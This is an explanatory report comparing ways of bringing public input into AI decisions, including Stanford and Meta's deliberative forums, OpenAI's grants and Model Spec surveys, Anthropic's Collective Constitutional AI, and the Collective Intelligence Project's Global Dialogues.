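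Fishkin's statements are shorter and differ slightly in emphasis from Siu's. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, he said after the 2023 forum that it had revealed the public's "considered judgments" about what people should be able to use AI for. Of the Industry-Wide Forum, he said that involving the public builds trust and helps align AI with society's values. Siu wants the public to help write the rules, whereas a company could accept both of Fishkin's statements and still make every decision itself.

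Goel has contributed mainly by building the platform and studying what happens on it. In their chapter on the platform, Gelauff, Goel and their colleagues mention trade-offs in AI governance as the kind of complex subject a mini-public can handle. Goel also teaches a Stanford course with Siu, and the description in Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence and Deliberative Democracy* covers the use of AI in deliberation and the need for effective regulation of AI. Past guest speakers have come from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Goel does not appear to have argued at length, in an essay, talk or interview, that deliberation should govern AI, and Siu's proposals should not be attributed to him.

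Siu says that deliberation makes people better informed, and results from the forums partly support this. Among the Americans at the wearables forum, the share who could describe frontier AI (the most advanced models) rose from 51 to 79 percent. The share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate, or present something false as fact, rose from 38 to 55 percent. But only 13 percent could say afterward what kind of data these models use, almost the same as before.

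How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who doesn't know how a model learns can still judge whether glasses should ask before recording a stranger, but would be poorly prepared to judge a proposal about what data companies may train on.

### Who sets the questions, and what companies do with the answers

Company sponsorship is the weakest part of the arrangement. Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad, but these criteria leave it plenty of room to choose. It also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. The forum's agenda had 12 main questions on topics such as memory, offensive jokes and romance, but none was about whether Meta should put chatbots in its apps at all.

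The organisers guard against bias mainly by having outsiders check the briefing materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, reviewers came from the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Indian academic institutions, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI. Some reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts. Outside review makes it harder for a company to slip in a one-sided argument, but it doesn't let participants add proposals that the organisers left out.

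The forums also serve as market research. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that the industry forum would "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want from agents. That information can lead to better products, but customers may want things the public would not allow, especially when the harm falls on someone else, such as a bystander being recorded by someone's glasses.

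More than 90 percent of the Americans at the wearables forum agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part. But 20 percent thought it had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, which is a high share for software meant to be neutral.

Meta does not have to act on any of the results, but it says it has acted on some. It credits the 2022 forum with a direct role in "mute assist", an automatic speech detection tool for people who build public virtual worlds. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta writes that the results of the chatbot forum guided features such as notifications about AI activity, informed its strategy on what chatbots remember, and helped a design team decide to give agents a more neutral default.

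These are the clearest links between a forum and a product, but the only evidence for them is Meta's own account. The company does not explain what its teams would have done without the forums, and it might well have built notifications and memory settings anyway. Mute assist is the most persuasive example because Meta names a specific tool.

Meta's account is also selective. Meta reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it, which 74 to 84 percent supported after deliberating. It does not mention that between 73 and 78 percent wanted chatbots kept to friendly companionship, or say whether it followed that result.

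In 2025 Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results and to support independent researchers evaluating the forum data. The Stanford lab said it would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what came of their input. These promises address a fair complaint, since people who give up a weekend to advise a company should hear what it did with their advice.

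Meta's disclosure of how it used the forums' results has been uneven. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, which Meta updated 17 months after the forum, describes what participants wanted but names no product or policy that changed as a result. Meta doesn't name one for the Industry-Wide Forum either. Its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says that product teams receive briefings on the findings.

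Meta answers that the forums deal with broad principles, which can take years to affect products and can guide many decisions along the way. That is reasonable for a principle such as consent, which participants supported in every forum on AI. But it also makes the forums' influence very hard to check, and some attitudes change quickly. In 2023, 50 percent of American participants thought AI had a positive effect on their lives before they deliberated, and 54 percent did afterwards. At the 2025 wearables forum, the share of Americans who thought so rose from 38 to 47 percent, which was still lower than the 2023 group's starting level. The two groups were different people, but a company relying on the 2023 results could be using outdated opinions.

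According to its *Governance Innovation*, Meta has since piloted a more direct method called Community Alignment, which uses people's preferences in developing Meta's models. Meta would still control how much those preferences count.

Siu says that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She calls for companies to make public input an essential part of product development and for policymakers to create frameworks that encourage deliberation, but she does not specify what the law should require. One modest option would be to require companies to respond publicly to each result and give reasons when they reject it.

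Deliberation can also inform lawmakers directly. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado to consider the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, they discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that build and use these systems. Like Meta, legislators can ignore such a poll, but if they act on it, the rules also bind companies that would never have sponsored a forum.

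## Other ways of bringing the public into AI decisions, 2023 to 2026

Stanford's forums record what people think after hours of discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly asked people to respond individually to short texts, and tried to turn the answers more directly into instructions for a model. The Collective Intelligence Project has worked with both companies.

### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), each team had to test a prototype with at least 500 people and publish its code and a report by October. The suggested questions included when a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support. OpenAI said that it cared more about better methods than about the answers, and that the results would not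 bind the company, at least for now. Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

One of the ten projects was on generative social choice. Most voting theory, including Goel's work on metric distortion, assumes that the options already exist. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) have a language model write the options, which are new statements for a chosen group. The model also predicts how well a statement would capture someone's view, based on what that person has written.

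Suppose 100 people need five statements, each representing 20 of them. The procedure looks for the statement that would best satisfy any group of 20, judged by the group's least satisfied member. It assigns them that statement, sets them aside and repeats the search among the other 80. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model did both jobs perfectly, no group of 20 would have good reason to feel ignored. For example, if all 20 rated an unused statement at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them would already have a statement they rated that highly.

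Real models make mistakes, so the team also ran a trial. It reduced the opinions of 100 Americans on abortion policy to five statements and showed these to 100 other people. In the second group, 84 people said the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The method describes a disagreement well, but someone still has to decide which of the five views a chatbot should follow.

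Another grantee, Democratic Fine-Tuning, used a chatbot to present people with difficult scenarios, such as a user asking for advice about abortion, and help them record the values behind their answers on "value cards". According to Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first run involved 500 Americans, and the team compiled the values that participants considered wisest into a "moral graph" for use in training.

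The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that opposing groups would both support. Every guideline it produced with American participants, even on vaccine information, had more than 72 percent support among each of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But each session included a few people who felt strongly that a chatbot should never refuse to answer, and majority voting led to a result they strongly disliked.

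Some of the lessons in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) apply to Stanford's method too. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, which is a good reason to use a control group and repeat a poll. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI and more supportive of what the models did. Speech recognition worked poorly for Tagalog and other Filipino languages, a problem for any platform that relies on automatic transcripts.

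### Public views on the Model Spec

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The team's later work has focused on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a round with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot where the best response is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

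People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may have agreed with people partly because it had already learned from data on human preferences, so the agreement rate is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems.

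OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into edits. In one, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its ranking closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked these against the reasons people had given. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated version missed.

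OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It announced which kinds it had accepted and rejected, a clearer response than Meta has given to most of its forums. But it did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI's latest published work of this kind appears to be *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026). It uses data from the same participants, who also rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, from -10 to 10, and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that don't contradict one another.

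The shorter version is easier to use, but it hides conflict. On a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another was to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

They then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores predicted group preferences better, matching the crowd's combined ranking in about 75 percent of comparisons.

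OpenAI still makes the decisions. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, so the 80 percent agreement was with an older version.

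### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a written account of how the model should behave. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to see what would happen if the public wrote one.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

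Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people submit short statements and vote on one another's, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

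Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not meet. They rejected, for example, a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot in 2023 could not do.

Polis placed people who voted alike close together on a map and divided them into two opinion groups. It scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that would agree and multiplying the two shares. If 95 percent of a large group and 60 percent of a small one agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74 and ranks higher, even if the first has more supporters overall.

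The cutoff was 0.723. Because neither share can be above 1, every statement that passed had estimated support from at least 72 percent of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper, praises the openness of written principles but says the collective process involves a kind of majority rule. This criticism is only partly fair, because a majority in one group could not outvote the other group. But a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group did not have this protection.

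The team based the cutoff on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. It took the highest-scoring public statements until it also had 95. Staff then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's version, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

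In this kind of training, a model writes pairs of answers, a language model judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle, and those judgments become the training signal. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public principles and another on the standard ones, and kept everything else the same.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The two models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and math. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a standard social bias test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and the standard model slightly more harmless.

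On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the standard model's, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. A constitution with broad public support therefore did not make the model's answers more like the public's. But when asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

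Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They also gave every principle the same weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

Anthropic does not appear to have repeated the exercise, but the company wrote in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on disability rights drawn from this research. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers and list several Claude models among the authors, but these credits mention no public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, describes the new constitution as an extended explanation instead of a concise list. That format would make it harder to insert 75 one-line principles from a vote.

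Anthropic has since consulted people in other ways. In a study published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 Claude users told the company how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Both groups of participants gave opinions and advice, but unlike the 2023 participants, they didn't vote on rules.

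### The Collective Intelligence Project

Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, listed first and second on the Anthropic study, worked at the Collective Intelligence Project. The nonprofit calls its public input exercises on AI "Alignment Assemblies," and OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would contribute to them.

The project's Global Dialogues are broader and are held regularly. In each round, roughly 1,000 people from many countries give written answers to questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. Unlike the Anthropic exercise, which produced rules for one model, the dialogues produce public data that any company or government can use. In 2025 the project also launched Weval, a website where people can write their own tests of how AI models behave.

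| | Stanford's platform | OpenAI's 2025 round | Collective Constitutional AI | Global Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A mini-public, often several hundred people | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people from many countries |
| Talk or vote | Talk by video, question experts, answer a survey twice | Rank answers and explain why, alone | Submit statements and vote on them | Write answers and vote on others' |
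| What the AI does | Transcribes, flags abuse, sends nudges | Writes the answers, applies the Model Spec, proposes edits | Groups voters by opinion, then learns from the principles | Helps analyse the answers |
| What comes out | Opinions before and after discussion | Proposed edits to the Model Spec | 75 principles and a trained model | Public survey data |
| Who must act on it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

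### An illustration: an agent with the user's money

Should an AI agent ask before it spends the user's money? The proposals and votes in this illustration are invented.

On Stanford's platform, organisers might offer three proposals: the agent always asks before buying something, it asks only above a limit the user has set, or it decides for itself. A participant whose account is often nearly overdrawn might explain that an unexpected $40 charge could make them miss a bill. Another might say that an agent that asks about every bus fare is useless. The group could consult an expert about who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Afterwards, the organisers might report that support for a spending limit had risen from 45 to 60 percent, along with the reasons people gave. Real participants at the Industry-Wide Forum considered a similar safeguard.

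In OpenAI's procedure, participants would see a request such as "Get me a cheap flight to Chicago" and four responses. In one, the agent would buy a ticket at once, and in another it would ask first. Participants would rank the responses and might add a comment such as "show me the total before paying". OpenAI would compare the ranking with the Model Spec, under which models should already limit irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises while still getting the task done quickly. Staff might then clarify that a non-refundable ticket needs approval.

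On Polis, someone could submit "The AI should always ask before spending my money". If 90 percent of one group and 85 percent of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.77 and become a training principle. A conflicting statement, "The AI should finish tasks without bothering the user", could also pass. Nobody would have to reconcile the two, so the model could be trained on both without a rule for whether to ask before paying a bus fare to complete a task.

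Generative social choice would keep the disagreement visible. If 40 of 100 people wanted the agent to always ask, 40 wanted a limit and 20 wanted it to decide, two of the five statements could represent each of the larger groups and one could represent the smallest. The Global Dialogues could show whether the split differs between countries. In both cases, a company would still have to choose the default.

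### Talking or voting

Live discussion is demanding mainly because it takes so much of people's time. If 1,000 people deliberate for 2.8 hours each, as in the schedule for the 2020 event in Japan, they spend 2,800 hours in total, compared with about 330 hours if they each vote on statements for 20 minutes. Voting is also easier to repeat, which matters if opinions change as often as OpenAI's grantees found.

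Another advantage of statement voting over Deliberative Polling is that the public can add to the agenda, whereas organisers choose the proposals in a Deliberative Poll. Someone who thinks that agents should never handle money can say so on Polis, and others can vote for it. The output is also already in words that a company can train on, while someone still has to turn a poll result, such as a rise from 45 to 60 percent, into a rule.

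Polis users vote on opinions they dislike, but they do not have to hear or answer the reasons behind them, and nobody tells them when they have misunderstood something. *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that discussion between participants could produce "a more reflective public voice". OpenAI also concluded that people need more context and time, because its participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another.

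How much this matters depends on how far people already agree. On a typical statement in the Anthropic exercise, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. Hours of discussion would add little to a principle such as being respectful, but they would be more useful for the bus fare, where two popular principles conflict and some people have more to lose than others.

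There is also a case against relying on informed views. Most people who use an agent will not have spent a weekend discussing it, and a default that makes sense after a talk with experts may annoy them. A company that wants satisfied users might do better with quick reactions, though it has more reason to want considered views when deciding what an agent may do to other people.

In their position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) describe the usual choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". They think AI can ease this trade-off by prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of comments and moderating discussions, all at little extra cost per person. No published study appears to have put the same AI question to a Deliberative Poll, a Polis vote and a ranking exercise. Finding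 out how often these methods lead to different rules would require randomly assigning people from one sample to each method, as the Finnish researchers did with moderators.

Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud warned in 2025 against treating the outputs of AI-assisted methods as binding, or using them to justify decisions already made. In Collective Constitutional AI, the number of public ideas included depended on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, so making the result binding would also have made that editorial choice binding. OpenAI's survey shows how easily public input could be used to justify an existing decision. The company announced that people "largely agree with the Spec", although the participants had never read it.

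The warning complicates the case for anyone who, like Siu, wants more than voluntary experiments. A duty to respond publicly to a vote would be easier to reconcile with the warning than a duty to obey the result, because it leaves room to correct a badly designed vote.
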